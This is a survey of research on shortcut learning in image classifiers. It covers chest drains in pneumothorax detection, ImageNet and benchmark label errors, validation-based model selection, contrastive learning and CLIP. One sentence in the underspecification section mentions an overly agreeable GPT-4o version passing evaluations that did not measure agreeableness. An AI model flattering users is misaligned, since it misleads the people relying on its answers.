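How easily a network can detect each feature also matters. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) stacked two small pictures in each image. The lower one showed a coat or a dress and defined the class, and the upper one matched the class perfectly during training. When the upper picture was a handwritten digit, which is easier to classify than clothing, blanking it out reduced accuracy to 51%, about the same as guessing. When it was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than clothing, accuracy stayed at 99% after it was blanked out. They conclude that spurious features do harm only if they are easier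 to learn than the real ones. A chest drain is a distinct man-made object, while even radiologists find pneumothorax hard to see.

### Accuracy with and without drains

Studies of these classifiers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

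In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a standard image network, DenseNet-121, trained on the NIH data. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax images. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.940 for cases with drains and 0.770 for cases without.

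The classifier did worst on untreated patients, which is not visible in the overall figure. These patients most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the problem without drain labels, by clustering the pneumothorax images according to the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 84% of images in the cluster with few errors and 17% of images in the cluster with many. The same method failed to separate the problem groups in a set of bone X-rays.

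Other researchers found similar gaps. Murali and colleagues trained their own DenseNet-121 and measured 0.94 with drains and 0.74 without, using the same healthy patients for both comparisons. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) compared performance with and without drains on the NIH data and on CheXpert, a Stanford collection in which two data science students labelled the drains. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues tested six models trained to match X-rays with text, and five did better on images with drains.

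A gap in accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses drains. Patients with and without drains may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse, that make one group easier to diagnose. Changing only the drain in an image would give stronger evidence.

### Shortcuts that survive an outside test

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran such a test on a different disease. Early COVID-19 classifiers often learned from positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and negative X-rays from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. On images from Spanish hospitals, the models lost half their predictive performance.

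Maps of influential pixels often highlighted the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between image sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. At most 4 of 1,000 swaps of random same-sized patches had a larger effect. So the model used the markers, at least on the images tested.

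Testing at another hospital exposed part of the problem, but it can reveal only shortcuts that fail there. Networks could also identify a patient's sex, and the direction of the X-rays through the body, at hospitals outside their training data. If either property correlates with the disease at both the training and test hospitals, a model that relies on it will score well at both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

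The association between drains and pneumothorax is likely to carry over to outside test sets in the same way, because hospitals everywhere use drains to treat pneumothorax. A test has to evaluate patients with and without drains separately to reveal the problem, wherever the images come from.

### Early and late layers

Shortcuts also leave traces inside the network. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added artificial cues to CheXpert images with pneumothorax. The diffuse cue was faint random noise over the whole image, meant to imitate differences between scanners. The localised cues were a small square in a fixed position and one in a varying position, meant to imitate hospital tags and medical devices.

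Boland and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on the altered images and another on the originals, then fitted linear probes for pneumothorax to the intermediate layers. If a probe gives an image probability f(x) of disease, its confidence is |f(x) − 0.5|. With the noise cue, confidence rose far above that of the clean network in the earliest layers. With the squares, a large difference appeared only in later layers. They suggest that noise consists of simple, low-level features, while a shape takes more processing to recognise.

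Murali and colleagues found traces of drains in the early layers of their network, although by this account a real drain should appear late because it is localised. They measured prediction depth, the earliest layer after which a nearest-neighbour classifier's answer no longer changes. In their DenseNet-121, the answer for many NIH images settled in the first few layers, where heat maps highlighted drains and irrelevant marks. The average depth was 53 when every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and 75 when none did.

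The two studies used different networks and measures, and a nearest-neighbour prediction can settle long before a linear probe's confidence rises. Early layers could also detect a drain's sharp edges, unlike the meaning of a square whose position varies. The depth at which a shortcut appears therefore depends on the cue, the network and the measurement, so a drain can't be identified from a late rise in confidence alone.

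### Seventeen probes on MedCLIP

In August 2026, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, applied the method of Boland and colleagues to real drains. MedCLIP is a model trained on medical images and text, and its image encoder is a ResNet-50 with 16 blocks. The researchers attached a linear probe to each block and another to the final averaged output. They froze the encoder and trained only the probes, on 69,625 NIH images with pneumothorax labels mined from reports. They used drain labels only to divide the test images into groups.

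Confidence stayed low and stable over the first 13 blocks, then the groups diverged. Images with pneumothorax reached a confidence of 0.35 to 0.41, with or without a drain, while images without pneumothorax stayed below 0.25. Among images without pneumothorax, confidence was higher when there was a drain. Pedersen and colleagues read the late divergence as consistent with a localised shortcut. The same divergence would be expected if real signs of pneumothorax became readable at that depth, since confidence also rose for patients without drains. The study had no encoder trained on drain-free data for comparison.

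The final probe's AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in earlier studies. But Pedersen and colleagues also divided the negative images by drain status, and a small gap measured this way is weak evidence that a model ignores drains. In the two-weight example, the drain determines every answer. Comparing each kind of positive image with all negative images gives an AUROC of 0.95 with drains and 0.60 without. Comparing positive images only with negative images of the same drain status gives 0.75 in both groups, because the drain raises positive and negative scores equally.

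The drain labels were also unreliable. People labelled drains in the images with pneumothorax, and a network that Sourget and colleagues had trained on those annotations labelled the rest. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, three had a small drain but were labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate. However, 46% of test images without pneumothorax were labelled as having a drain, which seems high even though doctors also use drains to remove fluid. The network had been trained only on images from pneumothorax patients, among whom drains are common, so it may have labelled drains too often in other patients.

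Errors in the drain labels put some X-rays in the wrong group, which distorts the comparison between groups. If two groups are equally large and a random 20% of each belongs in the other, the measured difference in their average confidence is 60% of the true difference. Systematic errors, such as overlooking small drains, could make the measured difference too small or too large.

The pneumothorax labels raise a different problem because the probes were trained on them. If a probe predicts these labels well, the layer contains something correlated with the label, which could be the edge of the lung, the drain or both. The probe may have learned to rely on drains that the frozen encoder merely represents. Comparisons between layers are safer because every probe was trained on the same labels, so the rise at block 13 shows that information about the label becomes easier to read there. To identify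 that information, researchers would need test images with carefully checked labels in which drains are equally common with and without pneumothorax. To show that a classifier uses it, they would also have to edit the drain in the images or remove the direction that represents it from the activations.

### Remedies

Many methods for reducing reliance on a shortcut need to know which training images contain it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that this information is often incomplete or missing in medical data. To reduce the need for it, Boland and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on a fifth of the data, chosen to be free of the shortcut, and a "student" on the rest. The student learned from the labels on its images and from a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher's probes at intermediate layers.

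They measured the difference in sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the model finds) between images that fit the training association and images that break it. When the cue matched the label perfectly, ordinary training on CheXpert gave the largest possible difference, 1.00, for both noise and a fixed square. The teacher reduced it to 0.38 for noise and 0.08 for the square. Matching only the teacher's final answers left it at 0.83 and 0.66, respectively. The method still needs someone to recognise the shortcut and pick clean images. For these two cues, results worsened noticeably when 5% of the teacher's positive images contained the cue.

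A clinician can sometimes supply this knowledge directly. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, had a coding agent build a pneumothorax classifier from a clinician's request that it not depend on drains. The partial correlation they used to measure reliance on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07, and AUROC on drain-free images improved in every patient group tested. The share of false positives that came from images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role.

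In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) correct a trained network's scores without changing the network. They argue that ordinary training fits the scores for images with and without drains to how common the disease is in each group. Suppose 75% of training images with drains show pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. To adjust both groups to a prevalence of 50%, one divides the predicted odds of disease by 3 for images with drains and multiplies them by 3 for the others. Kina and Petersen use validation data to fit a more flexible version of this correction separately for each group.

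The hardest test compared patients who had pneumothorax but no drain with patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. A DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.23, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually ranked the patient with only a drain above the patient with only pneumothorax. A difference in how visible the disease is could hardly explain that. Correction raised the AUROC to 0.73 on this test, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on the easy comparison, where drain and disease went together.

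Kina and Petersen conclude that the network still held diagnostic features and that its output layer was the main bottleneck. The evidence supports the first claim well, because the correction uses only the final score and the drain status. The score must therefore already have contained information about the disease, which the effect of the drain had hidden. The correction requires the drain status of every new patient, and the CheXpert test set held only 100 images. The correction also worked best among the methods tried on SIIM-ACR, a dataset whose pneumothorax labels come from outlines drawn on the images instead of from reports.

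Synthetic image editing breaks the association in the training data itself. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds a disease to a real X-ray from a written prompt while keeping most of the patient's anatomy. Radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. Cooke and colleagues used the tool to test whether classifiers treat one disease as a sign of another, and found that adding a single disease to a normal X-ray often raised the predicted probability of unrelated ones.

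Training on real and edited images together reduced this effect. AUROC rose by 3–19% on internal tests, and by 1–11% on external tests for five of six diseases. The study did not cover pneumothorax or drains, so we don't know whether the method would work for them. The method also created a new, milder shortcut. Each edited image had only one added disease, and the trained model tended to underestimate the probability of other diseases when one was present.

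## ImageNet and the validation data that decide which model is kept

An engineer who builds a chest X-ray classifier usually trains many versions of the network and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the validation data. If some versions rely on chest drains and others on the lung, the choice of validation images and labels can determine which kind a hospital uses.

Validation data don't change the weights directly, so they can only be used to select among features that training has already produced. Their effect can still spread, because engineers reuse settings and designs that scored well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that researchers adopted dropout and batch normalisation (rescaling activations during training) because both raised scores on ImageNet. ImageNet's labels therefore influenced the design of networks that never trained on its pictures.

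### When wrong labels change the choice

Suppose a share ε of the validation labels is wrong. A model's measured accuracy is then

(1 − ε)·a + ε·m,

where a is its accuracy on the correctly labelled items and m is how often it gives the annotator's wrong answer on the others. With two classes and random errors, m = 1 − a on average, and the measured accuracy becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)·a. For any error rate below one half, this rises with a, so the better model still scores higher if there are enough validation data.

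Systematic errors in validation labels can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 6% of the labels are wrong. Model A is right on 80% of the correctly labelled items and repeats 10% of the annotator's mistakes, so its measured accuracy is 75.8%. Model B is right on 79% and repeats 40% of the mistakes, so its measured accuracy is 76.7%. The engineer keeps B, although A would score higher on corrected labels if it did at least as well as B on the mislabelled items.

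Model B could plausibly have learned these mistakes from its training labels, because people often produce training and validation labels by the same process, as they did for ImageNet.

### How ImageNet got its labels

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual ImageNet competition, which began in 2010 and drew teams from more than fifty institutions. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) reports that ImageNet's creators took class names from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and entered them into image search engines. Each picture's proposed label came from the query that found it, so a picture found with "whippet dog" received the proposed label "whippet".

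Workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at a grid of pictures next to the description of one class and selected every picture that contained an object of that class. Their instructions were to ignore other objects. They never chose between labels and didn't know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and while this procedure removes pictures with no dog in them, it is poor at catching pictures of the wrong breed.

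Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers the same kind of question about 10,000 validation pictures, but with several plausible labels for each picture. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. In such cases the official label came largely from the search engine, and the human check added little.

A single label also fails when a picture shows several things. More than a fifth of the pictures (2,156) contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. Models were over 10% less accurate on these pictures, but the gap almost vanished when Tsipras and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it named any object in the picture.

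For 650 of these pictures, most workers chose a main object that differed from the official label. Models nevertheless predicted the official label far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a more prominent military uniform, but the helmet is uncommon in pictures labelled "military uniform". A network therefore gains accuracy by predicting "pickelhaube" when both are present.

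Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled all 50,000 pictures in the validation set. When the models and the official label did not all agree on a picture, five workers judged up to eight candidate labels side by side. This gave 46,837 pictures one or more acceptable labels each. The other 3,163 had none and were dropped.

Beyer and colleagues then calculated how often a model would match the official label if it always picked an acceptable label but had no information about the labelling process. For "desktop computer" the figure was only 30%, because most of these pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two strong models matched the official label 71% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that such models exploit biases in the labelling procedure.

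The official label usually names the most prominent object, so the models could match it just by naming that object. This doesn't explain the results for the 650 pictures in which workers considered something other than the labelled object to be the main one. However, both studies measured only behaviour. Neither removed the uniform from a picture, or a direction from the activations, to find out which feature produced the answer.

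Progress also looked smaller when measured with the new labels, especially among the stronger models. Each additional point of ImageNet accuracy went with 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. An engineer who chose between two leading models by their official scores was therefore choosing partly by how well each had fitted the original labelling procedure.

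### Label errors in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021) combined an algorithm with human checks to find mislabelled items in ten widely used test sets. A model first assigned class probabilities to examples it had not trained on. The algorithm used these probabilities to estimate how often annotators had confused each pair of classes, and so how many labels were wrong. It then flagged that number of examples, starting with those whose official label looked least likely compared with an alternative.

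Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged example and chose the official label, the label the model predicted, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the official label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. For two very large datasets, the workers checked only a random sample.

On average across the datasets, workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors. The error rate averaged 3.3%, with 0.15% for MNIST, 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged examples. Experts later reviewed a sample of ImageNet pictures that the algorithm had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of them, which would put ImageNet's total near 20%. But only 3.2% had a clear replacement label. In most of the others, both candidate labels fitted the picture or neither did.

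Northcutt and colleagues next compared 34 published ImageNet models. Correcting the labels and removing pictures with no clear answer left the ranking on the full validation set largely unchanged. But the ranking reversed on the 1,428 pictures for which workers had agreed on a replacement label. On these pictures, NASNet, a large network, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first.

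The originally mislabelled pictures made up only 2.9% of the corrected validation set, too few to change the models' overall ranking. To imitate a noisier dataset, Northcutt and colleagues randomly deleted correctly labelled pictures, which raised the share of originally mislabelled ones. Once that share reached 9%, ResNet-18 scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

The method may partly explain the size of the reversal. A ResNet-50 had suggested the replacement labels, so the 1,428 pictures are all cases where its suggestion was preferred to the official label. This selection could favour similar networks, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

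The cause is also unclear. Large networks may have learned the error patterns from the training labels, or researchers may have kept designs that happened to fit the errors in the validation labels. Only the second explanation involves selection, and Northcutt and colleagues leave the question to later work.

### Models that tie on validation data

Perfect labels don't guarantee a good choice of model either. In the earlier model with score a·y + b·s, if the mark s agrees with the true label y on every training and validation image, then any weights with a + b = 1 give zero squared loss. The model with weights (1, 0) ignores the mark and the model with weights (0, 1) uses only the mark, yet both score 100% on the validation data.

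D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data. The validation score gives no reason to prefer one over another, and which one training produces can depend on something as arbitrary as the random starting weights. In the chest drain case, by contrast, using the drain improves accuracy on ordinary hospital data, so validation on that data favours the shortcut.

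To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on distorted versions of the validation pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test | Average accuracy of 50 networks | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9% | 0.1 |
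| Pixelated pictures | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Pictures with altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

Validation accuracy barely predicted which copies would do well on the distorted pictures. Although the copies' accuracy on ObjectNet varied little, two copies gave different answers to 51% of its pictures on average, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes.

An experiment on the language model BERT comes closer to identifying the feature involved. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All the models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had the models rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. In one model, the difference between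 the two ratings closely followed the share of women in each profession in the United States, while in another the link was much weaker.

Because the sentences differed only in the gendered word, this test shows that gender affected the output. Human ratings of ordinary sentence pairs had not revealed a difference between the two models. Similarly, an overly agreeable version of OpenAI's GPT-4o could pass evaluations that did not measure agreeableness.

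### Choosing by the worst group on Waterbirds

Validation data can break such a tie if they include examples where the cue and the label disagree. Researchers often study this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most training pictures show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and a model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. After ordinary training, that group is usually waterbirds on land, about 1% of the training pictures.

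*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method, JTT, that needs no background labels in training. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats many times the training pictures the first got wrong. The engineer still has to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat those pictures. Liu and colleagues made these choices in two ways, and did the same for two related methods, CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure. CVaR DRO concentrates on whichever examples currently have the highest loss, while Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network.

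| Method | Worst-group test accuracy, settings chosen by average validation accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy, settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% |

The training labels were the same in both columns. Choosing models by average accuracy tended to favour longer training and weaker regularisation (a smaller penalty on large weights). A few group labels were enough to do better. JTT reached 86.9% with 119 group-labelled validation pictures, though it reached 76.0% with half as many.

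Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared seven methods on four datasets and found that group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. Without group labels in the validation data, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. One method that used group labels throughout training still lost 15 points.

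As with the remedies for chest drains, someone first has to recognise the shortcut. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) treats using such validation data as leaking information about the test set, so its Waterbirds experiments selected models using only pictures in which bird and background matched.

Another option is to let the network infer the groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) used inferred groups to compute a validation score. During training on Waterbirds, this score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with true worst-group accuracy. The correlation was only 0.43 on the dataset where it was lowest, but the model the score selected there still performed well.

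### Three selection rules in DomainBed

Differences in selection can also look like differences between training methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed to compare methods meant to help image classifiers cope with new kinds of pictures. Each dataset comes from several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The researchers hid one source for testing, trained on the others, and repeated this for every source. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among the resulting models by three rules:

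- accuracy on held-out pictures from the training sources
- accuracy on a training source left out of training, averaged over the sources
- accuracy on validation pictures from the hidden source

The last rule uses information about the hidden source, so it is not a fair test, but it helps show whether better models were available. The study trained 45,900 networks across nine methods, seven datasets and three complete repetitions.

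In Colored MNIST, one of the datasets, the relationship between a digit's colour and its label differs in each source. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method designed for such cases, searches for features on which the same final classifier works best in every training source.

| Validation pictures | Ordinary training, average of seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
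|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from training sources | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| From a left-out training source | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| From the hidden source | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM was no better than ordinary training when models were selected on validation pictures from the training sources, and almost 12 points better when they were selected on pictures from the hidden source. IRM's search had produced networks that coped with the change of colours, but selection on the training sources missed them. A paper that tuned IRM on the hidden source and ordinary training on the training sources would have credited the whole 18-point gap to the training method.

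No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average over the seven datasets under any single rule for choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is "a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model", and they consider a method incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose them.

### Two sets of labels for the same X-rays

The official labels discussed so far were wrong, incomplete or uninformative, but sometimes two careful sets of labels record different things. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, July 2026) reports a study of 650 X-ray examinations from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists labelled the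 written reports without seeing the images.

Across 12 findings, 59% of the positive image labels (469 of 794) were negative in the reports, and 40% of the positive report labels (245 of 618) were negative in the images. Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's κ, which penalises a disagreement between "positive" and "negative" more than one involving "uncertain". Unweighted κ is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

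For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, the two radiologists agreed almost perfectly about the reports (κ = 0.94), but agreement between report labels and image labels was only about 0.22. A radiologist writing a report can use the patient's history to tell consolidation from other causes of a pale area on the X-ray, but someone with only the image often can't. The disagreement is therefore systematic, and more careful annotators would not remove it.

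The main comparison of models covered the four findings with at least 50 positive cases, which did not include pneumothorax. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the model that ranked first on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. For consolidation, the model that ranked first on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels. The ranking barely changed for pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, which is easier to recognise without the patient's history (the rank correlation was about 0.96). One model had the best average across the four findings under every set of labels.

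Some of the large moves in the ranking may reflect small differences in performance, since many of the best models had similar scores. But the choice of labels could still change which of those models a hospital picks. Fytas and colleagues don't recommend one kind of label for every purpose. Image labels suit testing what is visible in the picture, while report labels suit testing agreement with the clinical interpretation.

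Labels taken from a radiology report can depend on which section is used. On 735 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, a public American collection of chest X-rays, labels from the "Findings" and "Impression" sections of the same reports agreed with an average κ of only 0.31.

### Answer keys for language models

Developers of language models also compare candidates on benchmarks, which are often sets of questions with an answer key. In an audit for *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the keys of 612 questions. Most of these had divided the leading models or been missed by all twelve models tested. Claude saw neither the models' answers nor the reason each question was included. After a second pass, 125 questions still had a suspect key, because the answer was wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no more defensible than another.

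Removing these questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and separated two models that had been tied, but otherwise left the order of the twelve models unchanged. In terms of the earlier formula, the faulty answer keys had lowered every model's score by about the same amount, so they distorted the scores much more than the choice of model.

This won't hold for every benchmark. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* warns that a few percent of wrong labels can decide the ranking when the leading systems score within a point of one another. Error rates also vary between benchmarks. The developers of the Arabic language model *Jais 3* (2026) removed 5.3% of 69,168 benchmark items after an audit, but the share ranged from 0.6% in one benchmark to 18.2% in another. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some errors to older datasets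 that newer benchmarks had copied without correction.

A language model used to audit labels may share the mistakes of the models under test. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) illustrates how much an audit's result can depend on the judge. It audited the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 label errors, but only 38 remained when two other language models also had to agree.

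## CLIP and other models trained without labels

A model trained without labels still learns from human decisions about which pictures belong together, how to alter them and what to leave out of the data. People can't find faults in these decisions by checking a list of labels or an answer key, because there isn't one. Engineers often build many classifiers on one such model, so a fault in those decisions can affect all of them.

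### Contrastive learning

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method for images. It takes a batch of N pictures and makes two altered copies, or views, of each. An encoder turns every view into activations h, and a small extra network turns h into a vector z. If i and j are views of the same picture, the loss is

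ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The sum runs over the other 2N − 1 views, and the temperature τ sets how much the most similar views dominate it. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct partner. The loss is an ordinary classification loss, except that the "label" is the identity of the picture. After training, engineers discard the small network and use h.

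A toy encoder shows how the choice of views decides what the model keeps. Suppose each picture has a shape c and a colour k, each +1 or −1 at random, and the encoder outputs z = (√w·c, √(1−w)·k). The similarity of two views is then w·cc′ + (1−w)·kk′, so w is the weight on shape. In a large batch, the loss is smallest at a value of w that depends on the alterations:

- If they change neither property, w = 0.5, because shape and colour both help to tell pictures apart.
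- If they randomise the colour, w = 1. Colour no longer helps to find the partner, and half the time it makes the two views less alike.
- If they preserve colour but change the apparent shape in 20% of pairs, w is about 0.27 (with τ = 0.5), so most of the weight goes to colour.

Declaring two views "the same" therefore labels whatever differs between them as irrelevant. If the views differ in colour, the model can learn to discard colour even though no written label mentions it.

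### What the alterations remove

SimCLR crops each picture at random, distorts its colours and blurs it. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) used crops that covered between 8% and 100% of the image. Two crops of one photograph may show different objects, but they usually share a range of colours. Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone were enough to tell pictures apart, so a network trained only on crops can take the shortcut of matching them by colour. When trained with only one kind of alteration, their network could match versions of the same picture almost perfectly and still learn poor features.

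They measured the quality of the features by training a linear classifier on them with ImageNet's labels. Stronger colour distortion raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a fully supervised network from 77.0% to 75.7%, presumably because that network had already learned from the labels when colour was useful. So ImageNet's labels helped to identify good alterations for a model that never trained on them.

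Those alterations don't suit every task. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) applied SimCLR to images of auroras. Colour distortion improved the classifier slightly but made the features worse for clustering and other uses, so the paper left it out.

Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research*, cite extensive tests in which the choice of alterations affected ImageNet accuracy more than the choice of self-supervised method. They also point out that changing the alterations can make some properties of a picture impossible to learn. Whether people need prior knowledge to design good alterations is still unresolved, since some recent work suggests they don't.

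Barlow Twins, a related method, also makes two versions of each picture by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to encode them alike. It differs mainly in how it stops the network from giving every picture the same encoding.

### Captions as supervision

OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), replaces the second view with a caption. It was trained on 400 million pictures collected from the internet with their accompanying text. One encoder processes the pictures and another processes the texts. A batch of N pairs has N² possible pairings, of which N are correct. The loss averages two classification tasks, finding the right text for each picture and the right picture for each text.

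Earlier researchers had called this kind of training unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised or supervised. Radford and colleagues called it "natural language supervision". Human judgement entered through the captions and the search for them. The team looked for image-text pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and names from English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

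CLIP's training alters images only by taking a random square crop, which does little to discourage the model from using colour or printed words. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, then switched to matching images with whole captions because it was several times more efficient. But matching requires only enough information to pick the right caption out of a batch of 32,768. If a caption repeats a company name painted on a truck, the model may be able to match the two by reading the name, without recognising the truck.

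### Tracing the similarity of two pictures

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was responding to unintentional cues from its handler (*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*). *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for similar behaviour in models trained without labels. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.

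A model without class outputs gives no answer to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained similarity instead. If Φₖ(x) is the value of unit k in the representation of picture x, the similarity of two pictures is y = Σₖ Φₖ(x)·Φₖ(x′). An older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), works backwards through the network and divides each unit's value among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. BiLRP does this for both pictures and multiplies the results:

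BiLRP(y) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ pairs every part of the first picture with every part of the second. Suppose the representation has a single unit that adds 3 for a logo and 1 for a wheel, and each picture contains one of each. The unit's value is 4 for each picture, so the similarity is 4 × 4 = 16. BiLRP assigns 9 of this to the two logos, 1 to the two wheels and 6 to the logo-wheel pairs.

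In this linear example the division is exact. In a deep network the division depends on the rules used to split each unit's value. BiLRP also doesn't involve changing a picture to see what happens, so it can help find a suspicious feature that nobody named in advance, but it can't confirm that the model uses that feature.

### COVID-19 and PubMedCLIP

PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues froze it and trained a linear classifier on its representation to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the positive images came from a GitHub collection, which drew on many sources. Of the 2,720 negative training images, 2,552 came from the NIH collection and 168 from GitHub.

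The classifier's class-balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images, was 88.6%. It got every NIH image right. On the GitHub images, its class-balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 images of healthy cases (40%). With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-positive images largely to writing on the X-rays. LRP showed that the classifier used marks in the upper right corner, typical of the NIH images, as evidence against COVID-19. Negative images from GitHub had different marks, which would explain why the classifier often misclassified them as positive.

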